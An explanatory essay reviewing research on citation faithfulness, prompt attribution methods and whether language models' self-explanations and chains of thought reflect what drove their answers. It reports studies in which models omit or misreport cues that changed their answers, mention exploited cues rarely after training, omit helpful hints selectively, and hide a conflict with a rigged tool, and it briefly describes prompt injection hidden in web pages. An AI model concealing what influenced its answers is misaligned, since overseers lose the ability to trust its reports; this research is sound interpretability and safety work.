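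The two studies don't show that Google's citations got worse over the summer. More than half of the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected came from searches about sports and entertainment, and the researchers checked each small claim against all the pages that an overview cited. Agnoli and colleagues checked whole statements, which can fail because of a single detail. The results also depend on the checking software. According to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), software that reads only the beginning of a cited passage can count several times as many citations as unsupported.

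Studies of other systems also vary widely:

- **Medical answers.** Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that 50 to 90 per cent of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 per cent of individual statements lacked support.
- **AI search and research tools.** *DeepTRACE* (2025) measured citation accuracy of 40 to 80 per cent in tools that search the web and write long reports. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which such tools scored 78 to 94 per cent, and another on which the best scored 65.
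- **Biomedical research.** In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), nearly all the papers that three open models cited were real, with GLM-5.1 the exception. But the share of real citations that fully supported the claim was 41 per cent for DeepSeek-V4, 30 per cent for Qwen3.6 and 4 per cent for GLM-5.1. The judges, which were language models, read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support elsewhere in the papers.

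Asking a model for exact quotations might solve much of the problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verifiable by Construction* with 14 models, 222 questions and four medical guidelines. They told each model to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim, then checked whether the quotation was exact and whether it supported the whole claim. They also searched the sections given to the model for better quotations. The table shows six of the models.

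| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported by it | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The larger models had little trouble copying text, but their quotations often covered only part of the claim. If the summary says "The museum closes at five on weekdays" and the quotation is "closes at five", the reader can't verify "on weekdays". The last column shows that the guidelines supported most of Claude Opus 5's claims, but the model quoted too little of that support. Its 37.1 per cent therefore measures how easily a reader can check the claims, not how many are true.

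How often a model cites sources is also a poor guide to its accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8 per cent of its responses and was 85.0 per cent accurate, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7 per cent and was 93.7 per cent accurate. The study covered only six models, too few to rule out a relationship, but Agnoli and colleagues found that the accuracy of health overviews was unrelated to how well their sources supported them.

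### A source can support a claim without having been used

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish between correct and faithful citations. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. A correct citation is also faithful if the document was retrieved for the prompt and had a causal effect on the statement. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany could write this from memory and then cite a retrieved page that agrees. The citation would be correct but not faithful, and the text would look the same as if the model had used the page. The researchers call this post-rationalization.

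To test whether a model's citations show which sources it used, researchers had Command R+, a model designed for retrieval, answer questions with citations. They took a few words that the model had cited a source for, added them to a different document, and ran the model again. Of the new answers that repeated those words, 12 per cent cited the altered document when it came from an unrelated search, and 57 per cent did when it had been retrieved for the question but not cited the first time.

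Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead, although the article was still in the prompt. The model switched citations in this way for 9 to 15 per cent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and 3 per cent on a set based on web pages. These figures cannot be compared directly with the earlier 57 per cent, because Khan and Bhuyan used another model and counted every claim, including those where the planted words did not reappear.

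The altered document now contains part of the claim, so citing it is arguably reasonable. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the planted words may also have changed how the model produced its second answer. The test therefore shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a document, but not which document the original answer depended on.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model the same question with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, copied activations from one run into the other, and measured how much this changed the model's tendency to start a citation. The decision relied heavily on whether the subject of the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less than they had expected. They could also change the citations almost independently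 of the answers. Strengthening the components involved by 20 per cent restored over 90 per cent of missing citations and hardly affected whether the answers were correct.

This is good evidence that citing and answering can be partly separate processes, though it comes from one small model and short factual questions. In the museum case, a chatbot that wrote "six" because of its training might cite the café line only because it contains the same hour.

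### What training has to supply

A prompt can elicit only what training has made possible. Schneider gives the example of a model that never saw the word "because". But this limit doesn't explain why a model often answers better when it writes out its steps, since the steps add no new information about the world.

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, suggest that the benefit comes from how training data is organised. A text usually covers a few closely related things. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and the page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages discuss the climate of France's capital in those terms. A model can connect the two by writing "Paris" first. In general, if *B* carries all the relevant information that *A* provides about *C*, then

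P(*C* | *A*) = Σ P(*C* | *B*) P(*B* | *A*)

where the sum covers all the possible values of *B*.

Suppose no training page gives the museum's closing time, but some pages indicate a 90 per cent chance that the city council runs it. Other pages show that 80 per cent of council museums close at five, compared with 30 per cent of other museums. The probability that this museum closes at five is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. A model that skips the step about the council may instead use the share of all museums that close at five.

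The researchers tested the idea with small GPT-2-style models and artificial data. Each dataset had 100 variables, some of which influenced others, and each training example showed the values of only some variables. They kept certain pairs of variables from ever appearing together, then asked the models to predict one member of a pair from the other.

When the training examples showed groups of closely connected variables, models predicted much better if they first generated values for other variables. Irrelevant variables did not help. The extra steps also helped little when each example showed nearly all the variables, or when variables were grouped with little regard to which ones influenced each other. Direct prediction was already nearly perfect for connected pairs that had appeared together in training. A model that was trained on closely connected groups and used intermediate steps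 also needed less than a third as much training as one that saw all the variables, including the pairs, and predicted directly.

The experiment gives a clear reason why steps can help, but the model's reasoning was a list of variables and values, far simpler than an explanation in English. Prystawski and colleagues also say that their findings apply less well to prompts with worked examples. The results fit those of Ruis and colleagues, who found that documents showing a method influenced answers to mathematical questions. Neither study covers what reinforcement learning has added since.

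Developers now train many models to reason at length without being asked. According to *Think Less, Locally* (2026), models such as DeepSeek-R1 write hypotheses, calculations, revisions and checks before they answer. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model therefore learns to write reasoning that tends to lead to a correct answer, as well as to imitate people's explanations. Pretraining still matters because reinforcement can only strengthen steps that the model sometimes produces. Developers can also adjust the length of the reasoning. *Think Less, Locally* finds points where a model keeps reasoning after it has enough information, and trains it to prefer shorter, correct continuations.

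Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't necessarily improve its explanations. Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it, using reinforcement learning on final answers. On one set of questions, planted words attracted 14.0 per cent of the original model's citations and 12.8 to 14.7 per cent of the agents'. On another set, the rate was 14.8 per cent for the original model and 18.6 per cent for the worst agent. The study could have missed differences of a few percentage points, but not a large improvement.

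Khan and Bhuyan propose including attribution in the reward. GopherCite's training used human approval of the quotations, but this would not be enough because raters cannot see whether the model relied on the quotations.

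## Which parts of the prompt caused the output?

Prompt attribution tries to score each part of the prompt by how much it contributed to the output. Citations aren't a reliable guide to this, because a model can cite a document that had no effect on its answer. The simplest method is to delete one part of the prompt and measure how much less probable the original output becomes.

Suppose the chatbot gives "six" a probability of 0.07 after "The museum closes at", and 0.01 after someone deletes the café line. The line's score is the drop in log-probability, ln 0.07 − ln 0.01 = 1.9. If deleting the line with the correct closing time raises the probability to 0.5, that line scores −2.0, because it made "six" less likely. The software computes the probability of words that have already been generated, so random sampling doesn't affect the score. It needs access to those probabilities, which the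 visitor can't see in a chat window, and must run the model once for every part it deletes.

A search for evidence that the museum closes at six would miss the café line, because the line doesn't support that claim. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of search corroborative attribution and the search for causes contributive attribution. Only contributive attribution can find a line that the model misread.

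### Deleting sentences at random

ContextCite is the best-known removal method, and it needs fewer runs than there are sentences. It applies LIME's approach to whole sentences, in four steps:

1. Choose a random subset of the sentences in the supplied text, with every subset equally likely.
2. Run the model on that subset and record the probability *p* of the original statement, holding the earlier part of the answer fixed.
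3. Convert *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but this quantity can take any value, which suits a linear equation better.
4. After a few dozen subsets, fit the equation *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …, where *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if it was not. The weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's score.

To explain one answer about the weather in Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 32 deletions from a 98-sentence text. Because ordinary regression can't find 98 weights from 32 results, they used LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. LASSO works well if only a few sentences matter. In this case two sentences mattered, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects.

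They tested the method on question answering and news summaries with Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 deletions, it matched or beat the alternatives, including attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning. Averaged attention weights did nearly as well on Llama but badly on Phi. They also used the linear datamodeling score, which here compares the predicted and actual effects of deleting random sentences. This test takes far less computation for prompts than for training data because no model has to be retrained, and the results are much better. A later comparison, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026), reports scores of 0.77 to 0.97 for ContextCite on three datasets and three models.

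The scores can help detect attacks. Attackers sometimes hide instructions in a web page, hoping a chatbot will fetch the page and obey them. When such an attack worked, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95 per cent of the time. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also got better answers by keeping only the highest-scoring sentences and running the model again.

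### Two sentences that state the same fact

Duplicates cause the same problem in a prompt as in training data. Suppose two sentences in the notice give the closing time, and the output's score is 4 if at least one is present and 0 if neither is. Deleting either sentence alone leaves the score at 4, so each gets an importance of 0, although deleting both would lower the score by 4.

The Shapley value, which Data Shapley applies to training examples, averages a sentence's contribution over every order in which the sentences could be added. Whichever of the two sentences is added first contributes 4 and the other contributes nothing, so each averages 2.

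A regression over all four subsets gives the same answer. The average score is 4 when the first sentence is present and 2 when it is absent, so its weight is 2. The second sentence also has a weight of 2, and the constant *b* is 1.

| Sentences kept | Actual score | Regression's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 |
| First only | 4 | 3 |
| Second only | 4 | 3 |
| Both | 4 | 5 |

The weights are sensible, but every prediction is off by 1 because no straight-line equation fits this pattern. The two methods agree only by coincidence. With three copies of the fact, each Shapley value is 4/3, but each regression weight is 1. ContextCite's penalty would shrink the weights further, and with few deletions it might favour one copy over another.

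Adding a term for the pair gives an equation that fits perfectly, 4*a* + 4*b* − 4*ab*, where *a* and *b* are each 1 if the corresponding sentence is present and 0 if it is absent. The last term is an interaction. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review that says "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods without interactions credit "never" and "fails" separately with making the review positive, even though "fails" is negative on its own, whereas SPEX identifies the effect of the two words together.

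Checking every possible group of words would take far too long. SPEX assumes that only a few interactions matter and chooses which parts of the prompt to delete using an error-correcting code, a scheme for recovering a message from a noisy signal. It can handle about 1,000 parts, while earlier interaction methods could handle only around 20. It reproduced the model's behaviour under random deletions up to 20 per cent better than methods that ignore interactions. However, with the settings Kang and colleagues used, a prompt of 1,000 parts needs tens of thousands of runs. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a successor that requires less computation, often needed only about 200 terms to describe the model's behaviour when classifying sentiment or captioning images.

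### Reducing the number of runs

Even ContextCite is slow when an application needs scores constantly. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influences through long conversations with AI agents, reports that ContextCite needs 64 runs over the conversation for each item explained, while methods that use attention weights need one.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, try to make attention weights reliable enough for this. A language model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and they do different jobs. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game, one head concentrated on the three distances in the text and two others on apparently unrelated words. The researchers' method, AT2, learns from a set of random deletions how far to trust each head. It can then score a new prompt from the attention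 weights alone:

score of part *i* = Σ *θ*ₕ × (attention from head *h* to part *i*)

Here *θ*ₕ is the learned weight for head *h*. AT2 was about as accurate as methods that repeat the deletions for every prompt, and several times faster. It needs access to the model's internals and has to be retrained for each model.

In November 2026, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues proved in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that the number of runs need not grow with the length of the prompt. Their algorithm slightly reduces the influence of many parts of the prompt at once, in random proportions, and uses the derivatives to estimate the effect of deleting each part alone. For a maximum error of about *ε*, it needs on the order of √ln(1/*ε*)/*ε* runs, each of which takes more computation than an ordinary run. The proof assumes that the model is "stable", which roughly means that complicated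 interactions between parts have little effect. So far the researchers have tried the algorithm on one question with 12 short passages, where they say that deleting each passage in turn may be faster. Because the algorithm estimates the effect of deleting one part at a time, it would still give both copies of a repeated fact a score of 0.

Some methods don't need the original model's probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a separate model to supply the scores. For image editors, *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) varies the words of an instruction such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing", measures how much the pictures change, and fits a linear model to the results.

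### Facts the model already knew

A line in the prompt can also repeat something the model learned in training. If the chatbot already learned that this museum closes at five, it may write "five" with or without the notice, and the line giving the closing time will then score close to zero.

Trinh and colleagues tested four removal-based methods, including ContextCite, on three open models before and after training the models on some cybersecurity documents. Each of the 1,987 test questions came with three passages from those documents and three from documents the models had not seen. The methods ranked the passages differently after the training. The researchers also tried to use the scores to tell which passages a model already knew, on the theory that removing a familiar passage should matter less. They were right about 50 per cent of the time, the same as guessing.

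A low score means that deleting the line would change the output little, but it doesn't show whether the model used the line. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to classify answers by their source. When either the prompt or the model's memory would have been enough on its own, the models relied on the prompt 87.1 per cent of the time. If the probes are right, a model often takes an answer from a line in the prompt even when it could have answered without that line.

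### Integrated Gradients

Removal compares the full prompt with a shorter one. Integrated Gradients instead follows a path from a baseline *x*′ to the actual input *x* and adds up the gradients on the way. The score of input *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

where *f* is the output being explained, such as the logit of "six", and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In a language model the inputs are embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, and a token's score is the sum over its list. In practice the software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps.

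If *f* is smooth enough, the scores satisfy a property called completeness:

Σ *A*ᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)

They therefore account for the whole difference between the output at the baseline and the output for the actual prompt.

The repeated fact shows why the path matters. If *a* and *b* vary smoothly from 0 to 1 in 4*a* + 4*b* − 4*ab*, the gradient for *a* is 4 − 4*b*. At the actual prompt, *b* is 1, so an ordinary gradient scores the sentence 0, just as a single deletion does. Along the path from an empty notice, *b* equals *α*, and the integral of 4 − 4*α* from 0 to 1 is 2. Each sentence therefore scores 2, and the scores add up to 4.

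If the baseline already contains the second sentence, *b* stays at 1 along the whole path and the gradient for *a* is always 0, so both sentences score 0. Completeness holds here too, since the output's score is 4 at both ends of the path. Completeness therefore can't determine which baseline to choose.

Text has no obvious baseline, though Steerling-8B has a better one than the usual zeros because it was trained on masks. The path is also a choice, and Nguyen cites two variants of the method that take other paths through the embeddings and get different scores.

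Completeness can also fail in practice. Nguyen tested a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. As the input moves along the path, the router switches sub-networks, which causes jumps in the output that the gradients don't capture. With 200 steps, the gap between the two sides of the completeness equation was typically 47 per cent of the change in output. Fixing the router's choices reduced it to 17 per cent. The scores were still useful, though. For 91 per cent of the tokens he tried to explain, removing tokens in order of score affected the output more than removing them in random order.

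### The Attribution Contract

Choosing a baseline means choosing which question to ask, and Nguyen argues that people who publish attribution scores often don't state the question. His Attribution Contract lists five things to specify. He illustrates it with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The table compares two questions about the last word.

| Element | What helped the model predict "noir"? | Which part of the prompt led to "noir"? |
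|---|---|---|
| Score | Log-probability of "noir" | Log-probability of "noir" |
| What is held fixed | Nothing | "Le chien est" |
| Output explained | "noir" | "noir" |
| Generation process | Left to right | Left to right |
| Parts that can receive a score | The prompt and "Le chien est" | The prompt only |
| Highest scores | "Le chien est" | "black" |

Both answers are correct, but using the first to answer the second question is the self-attribution fallacy. A developer who sees high scores on the model's own words might then change how the model picks tokens, when the problem is a confusing line in the source document.

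In Nguyen's 120-question experiment, 29 per cent of the attribution went to the model's own words, 25 per cent to the question, and 10 per cent to the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions. The remaining 36 per cent went to formatting tokens, much of it to the marker at the start of the text, which attracts attention in many models without carrying any content. When he held the model's own words fixed, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed, and on average only about half of the top five stayed the same.

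The choice of score also affects how prompt tokens are ranked. Nguyen explained the same output token by its logit, its probability and its log-probability. Few users would think of these as different questions, but the resulting rankings correlated at only 0.47 to 0.62.

The contract doesn't specify which question to ask, and its elements overlap, since anything held fixed can't receive a score. The separate entry for what is held fixed is still useful for things like the router's choices, which are not part of the text. All the measurements come from Integrated Gradients and very short answers, so the percentages will differ for other methods and longer answers. The basic advice is still sound, and following it takes one sentence in a paper.

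### The smallest change that removes a property

With attribution scores, the user still has to decide what to edit. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) search for the edit directly. They start with an output property that a classifier can detect, such as toxicity, and look for a small set of words or sentences in the prompt whose removal would make the property disappear. "Small" means that removing only part of the set would not be enough.

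Because the model samples its outputs at random, running the same prompt again may remove the property without any edit. Goethals and colleagues ran the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times on GPT-2, which wrote mostly gloomy stories but also some cheerful ones. They therefore define the explanation in terms of many runs. The user chooses a threshold and a way to combine the classifier's results, such as an average or the share of toxic outputs. With average sentiment and a threshold of zero, the explanation is "horrible", because removing that word raises the average above zero, though some stories are still gloomy. A user who wanted almost no gloomy stories would set a different threshold and might get a different explanation, or none.

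The algorithm replaces each word with underscores in turn, runs each version 10 times (100 for toxicity, which is rare), and keeps as an explanation any word whose absence takes the result past the threshold. It then tries combinations of the remaining words, smallest first, until it has five explanations or a minute has passed. This lets it handle the repeated fact, where the two sentences are an explanation only when taken together. The museum visitor could also use this method, because it requires only finished outputs, by counting how many of 100 summaries contain "six" with and without the café line.

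Ten runs are too few to trust a single result. Suppose a model writes a right-leaning article for a certain headline 60 per cent of the time, and the threshold is five runs out of ten. Masking a word that has no effect will still give fewer than five right-leaning articles about 17 per cent of the time. A headline of 12 such words would produce two false explanations on average. Anyone who plans to act on an explanation should first repeat the test with more runs.

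Taken together, the explanations helped predict which new headlines would lead to right-leaning articles. Goethals and colleagues collected the 20 words that most often explained right-leaning articles and looked for them in new headlines. The model OLMo-2 1B wrote right-leaning articles for 49.8 per cent of headlines containing many of those words and 38.3 per cent of random ones. Replacing the words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", reduced the 49.8 per cent to 31.4 per cent.

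Some of that reduction may have come from the rewording itself. In a separate study of story prompts, average negative sentiment fell from 0.39 to 0.28 when the researchers paraphrased the sentences that the explanations identified, but it also fell to 0.31 when they paraphrased random sentences.

The method finds nothing when the model behaves the same way whatever the prompt. If the model still outputs "six" after each deletion, the cause probably lies in its training.

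### Are shortened prompts a fair test?

Removing parts of a prompt may leave text unlike anything the model saw in training. Deleting "five" from the notice, for example, leaves "The museum closes at on weekdays". The model's output may then reflect how it handles broken text more than how it used the word "five". ContextCite's random subsets leave out half the sentences on average, so most of its evidence comes from texts very different from the original.

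The usual tests can't settle this, because they also delete text. Trinh and colleagues point out that each kind of method tends to do best on the test that most resembles it. ContextCite predicts the effects of random deletions well, and methods that approximate single deletions do well when the test removes the top-ranked passage.

The objection doesn't matter to a visitor who intends to delete the café line, because they want to know how the chatbot responds to the notice without it, even if the notice then looks odd. The objection matters more when someone uses a deletion to infer how the model processed the full text.

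Deleting whole sentences helps because the remaining text is usually grammatical. Goethals and colleagues used underscores to show the model where text is missing, and they got similar results with the models' own mask tokens. But text full of underscores is also rare in most chatbots' training data.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid gaps altogether. They keep the token's place in the prompt and average over everything that could have stood there, weighted by how likely the model finds it given the words on both sides. With *r* for the output and *p* for the prompt, the score is

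*A* = ln [ P(*r* | *p*) / Σₜ P(*t* | rest of *p*) P(*r* | *p* with *t* in that place) ]

A language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so the researchers use Bayes' rule to take the later tokens into account.

Suppose the model assigns the gap in "The museum closes at … on weekdays" a probability of 0.4 for "five", 0.3 for "six" and 0.3 for "four". The probability that the summary gives the closing time as "six" is 0.07 with "five" in the notice, 0.95 with "six" and 0.02 with "four". The weighted average is 0.32, so the actual word "five" scores ln(0.07/0.32) = −1.5. Having "five" in the notice made the wrong answer, "six", much less likely than a typical hour would have. Every prompt in the comparison was a normal sentence.

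The sum covers the whole vocabulary, so the method takes a lot of computation. Shilpika and colleagues tried it on only seven short prompts and eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The method also handles repetition poorly. If another line of the notice says that the museum closes at five, the model will fill the gap with "five" almost every time, so the word's score will be close to zero.

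## Does a model's account of its own reasoning match what it did?

Suppose the museum visitor asks the chatbot why it wrote "six", and it replies that it confused the café's hours with the museum's. The visitor could check this by deleting the café line, but most people would just read the reply. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a reply like this isn't an explanation.

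### The argument that models cannot explain themselves

In Sarkar's account, a chatbot asked to explain an output, such as a summary, runs the model again to generate the explanation. A real explanation of the mechanism would draw on the training data, parameters or activations that produced the output. If the model cannot draw on these when it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them. Requesting both in a single prompt may change the output, but the explanation is still ordinary generated text. Sarkar calls it an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe.

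He illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check them by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases.

The argument depends on its "if" clause. Sarkar is right about training data, since a chatbot can't look up which web page made "six" likely. But when the chatbot writes *E*, the notice and the summary are normally still in its input, and its attention layers draw on the activations at those earlier tokens. Some information about how it produced "six" is therefore available, and only experiments can show whether the model uses it. Being generated text doesn't make *E* inaccurate, because an accurate report would be generated text too. Sarkar has shown that self-explanations aren't guaranteed to be faithful, which is a weaker claim than his title.

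### Can a model report its own activations?

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Claude models by changing their activations and asking them what they noticed. He sets four conditions for introspection:

- **Accuracy.** The report is true.
- **Grounding.** The report would have been different if the internal state had been different.
- **Internality.** The model did not work out its state by reading its own output.
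- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registered the state internally before putting it into words.

A model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model is accurate, but its report isn't grounded if it is only repeating a phrase from training. Lindsey had only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

In one experiment, he recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control text. He then added the difference to the model's activations in a new conversation and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and linked it to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time with the best choice of layer and injection strength. Much stronger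 models now exist. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar test, in which the model is told that half the trials are controls with no injection. A model that always answered "yes" would be right in half the trials, so one of the scores also requires it to name the concept.

In an experiment closer to the visitor's question, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's answer as if the model had written it. When he asked about the word, the model usually called it an accident. But if he also added the activation pattern for "bread" before the word, the model accepted the word as intended and gave a reason for it. The model's account of its earlier output therefore depended on its earlier activations, which Sarkar's argument would rule out. The account was still false, since the model had not chosen the word, so this dependence alone doesn't make a report reliable.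 Lindsey stresses that failures of introspection remain the norm and that injecting concepts puts a model in an unnatural situation.

### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Researchers can also add something to the prompt that might change the answer, then check whether the model's chain of thought includes it. For example, the visitor might add "I think it closes at six", and the chatbot's answer might change from five to six. If the chain of thought omits the remark, it leaves out something that changed the answer.

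Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, using cues such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers or an answer attributed to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues tried six types of cue on two models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main results. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reinforcement learning on correct answers raised these rates modestly before they levelled off. When training led a model to exploit the cues more often, it mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

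Young ran a larger version with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. He asked each question once without a cue and once with each of six cues pointing to the same wrong answer. A cue counted as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times with the five cues he scored. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the cue. A second classifier searched for telltale phrases and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models. Young also searched for cue-related keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. The table shows results for eight of the models, in per cent.

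| Model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second classifier | Keywords in the reasoning | Keywords in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 94.7 | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 71.9 | 89.6 | 1.3 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3 | 96.0 | 97.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
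| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1 | 91.2 | 93.8 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 | 59.5 | 29.8 |

Larger models were not clearly more faithful. How often models acknowledged a cue varied widely with the type of cue, at least according to Claude Sonnet 4. They acknowledged a leaked answer key in 79.4 per cent of cases and a professor's opinion in 53.9 per cent. When the cue was a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, the rate was 35.5 per cent.

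These rates also depend heavily on the judge. For the professor's opinion, the second classifier gave 97.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9. The second classifier counted any reasoning that mentioned the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted only reasoning that relied on the professor. DeepSeek-R1's 74.8 per cent is nearly double its rate in 2025, perhaps because Young's cues were more explicit, the model had been updated, or the judges used different standards. A figure like 39 per cent therefore describes a model under one set of cues and one judge. Some of the 10,276 cases may not be real influence, because any change to a prompt alters some answers, and a few of those will match the suggested option by chance.

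*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks, without artificially planted cues. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically opposed questions and changes its argument to support that answer each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

### Leaving out a cause and misreporting it

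The cue test counts an explanation as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the cue. One can object that any readable explanation leaves out most of the calculation. The test gives the same score to a chatbot that omits the visitor's remark, by writing "I compared the hours in the notice", as to one that misreports the remark's effect, by writing "Your remark made no difference".

This objection is strongest for short final answers. Young interprets the gap between reasoning and answers as suppression, but his prompt asked the model to select exactly one option, so one would expect a brief answer that doesn't describe how the model reached it. The gap still matters to users who see only the answer.

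The objection is weaker when a long chain of thought argues for the suggested option from the content of the question. Without the cue, the model would have chosen another option. Even if every sentence in the argument is true, it gives the reader the false impression that it was enough to produce the answer.

Omissions can also be selective. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If lack of space were the only reason for omissions, the two rates should be much closer.

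### What happens when someone alters the reasoning?

Another test changes the reasoning itself. Suppose the chatbot writes "Six applies only to the café" before giving the closing time as five. A researcher could cut the reasoning off before that sentence, or change the sentence to "Five applies only to the café", and let the chatbot continue from there. If the answer is still five, it probably didn't depend on the sentence.

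In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether Claude models' answers depended on their written reasoning. They shortened the chains of thought, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. Those models are now very old, but the method is still in use.

If the answer stays the same after someone inserts a mistake into a model's written reasoning, the model may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. If the answer changes, the written reasoning affected it, but that reasoning could still omit another cue that influenced the answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) repeats an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that such faithfulness tests can only measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally. The objection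 is fair, but an inconsistency is still good evidence against an explanation.

Cue tests may make reasoning look worse than it is, because a model can follow a hint just by copying a letter, which takes no written steps. But a model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so if a problem such as a long calculation needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought may be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful".

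I find this convincing for the steps that a model has to write down, but those may not include everything that affected the answer. A hint could still determine which of two long calculations the model trusts. Stronger models can probably also do more of their work without writing it down. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an arithmetic problem whose answer, 491, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out while reading the question. The model was supposed to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

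Another way to ensure that a model's written reasoning affects the answer is to have other software run it. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a program, and running the program produces the answer. The program accurately shows how that last step produced the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote that program. The method also works only for problems that can be stated formally.

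### Can an observer predict what the model will do next?

Cue tests only work when cues mislead the model, and newer models are misled less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this a vanishing signal and propose a test that doesn't depend on the model making mistakes. If an explanation reveals how a model makes decisions, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

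The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a real case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.
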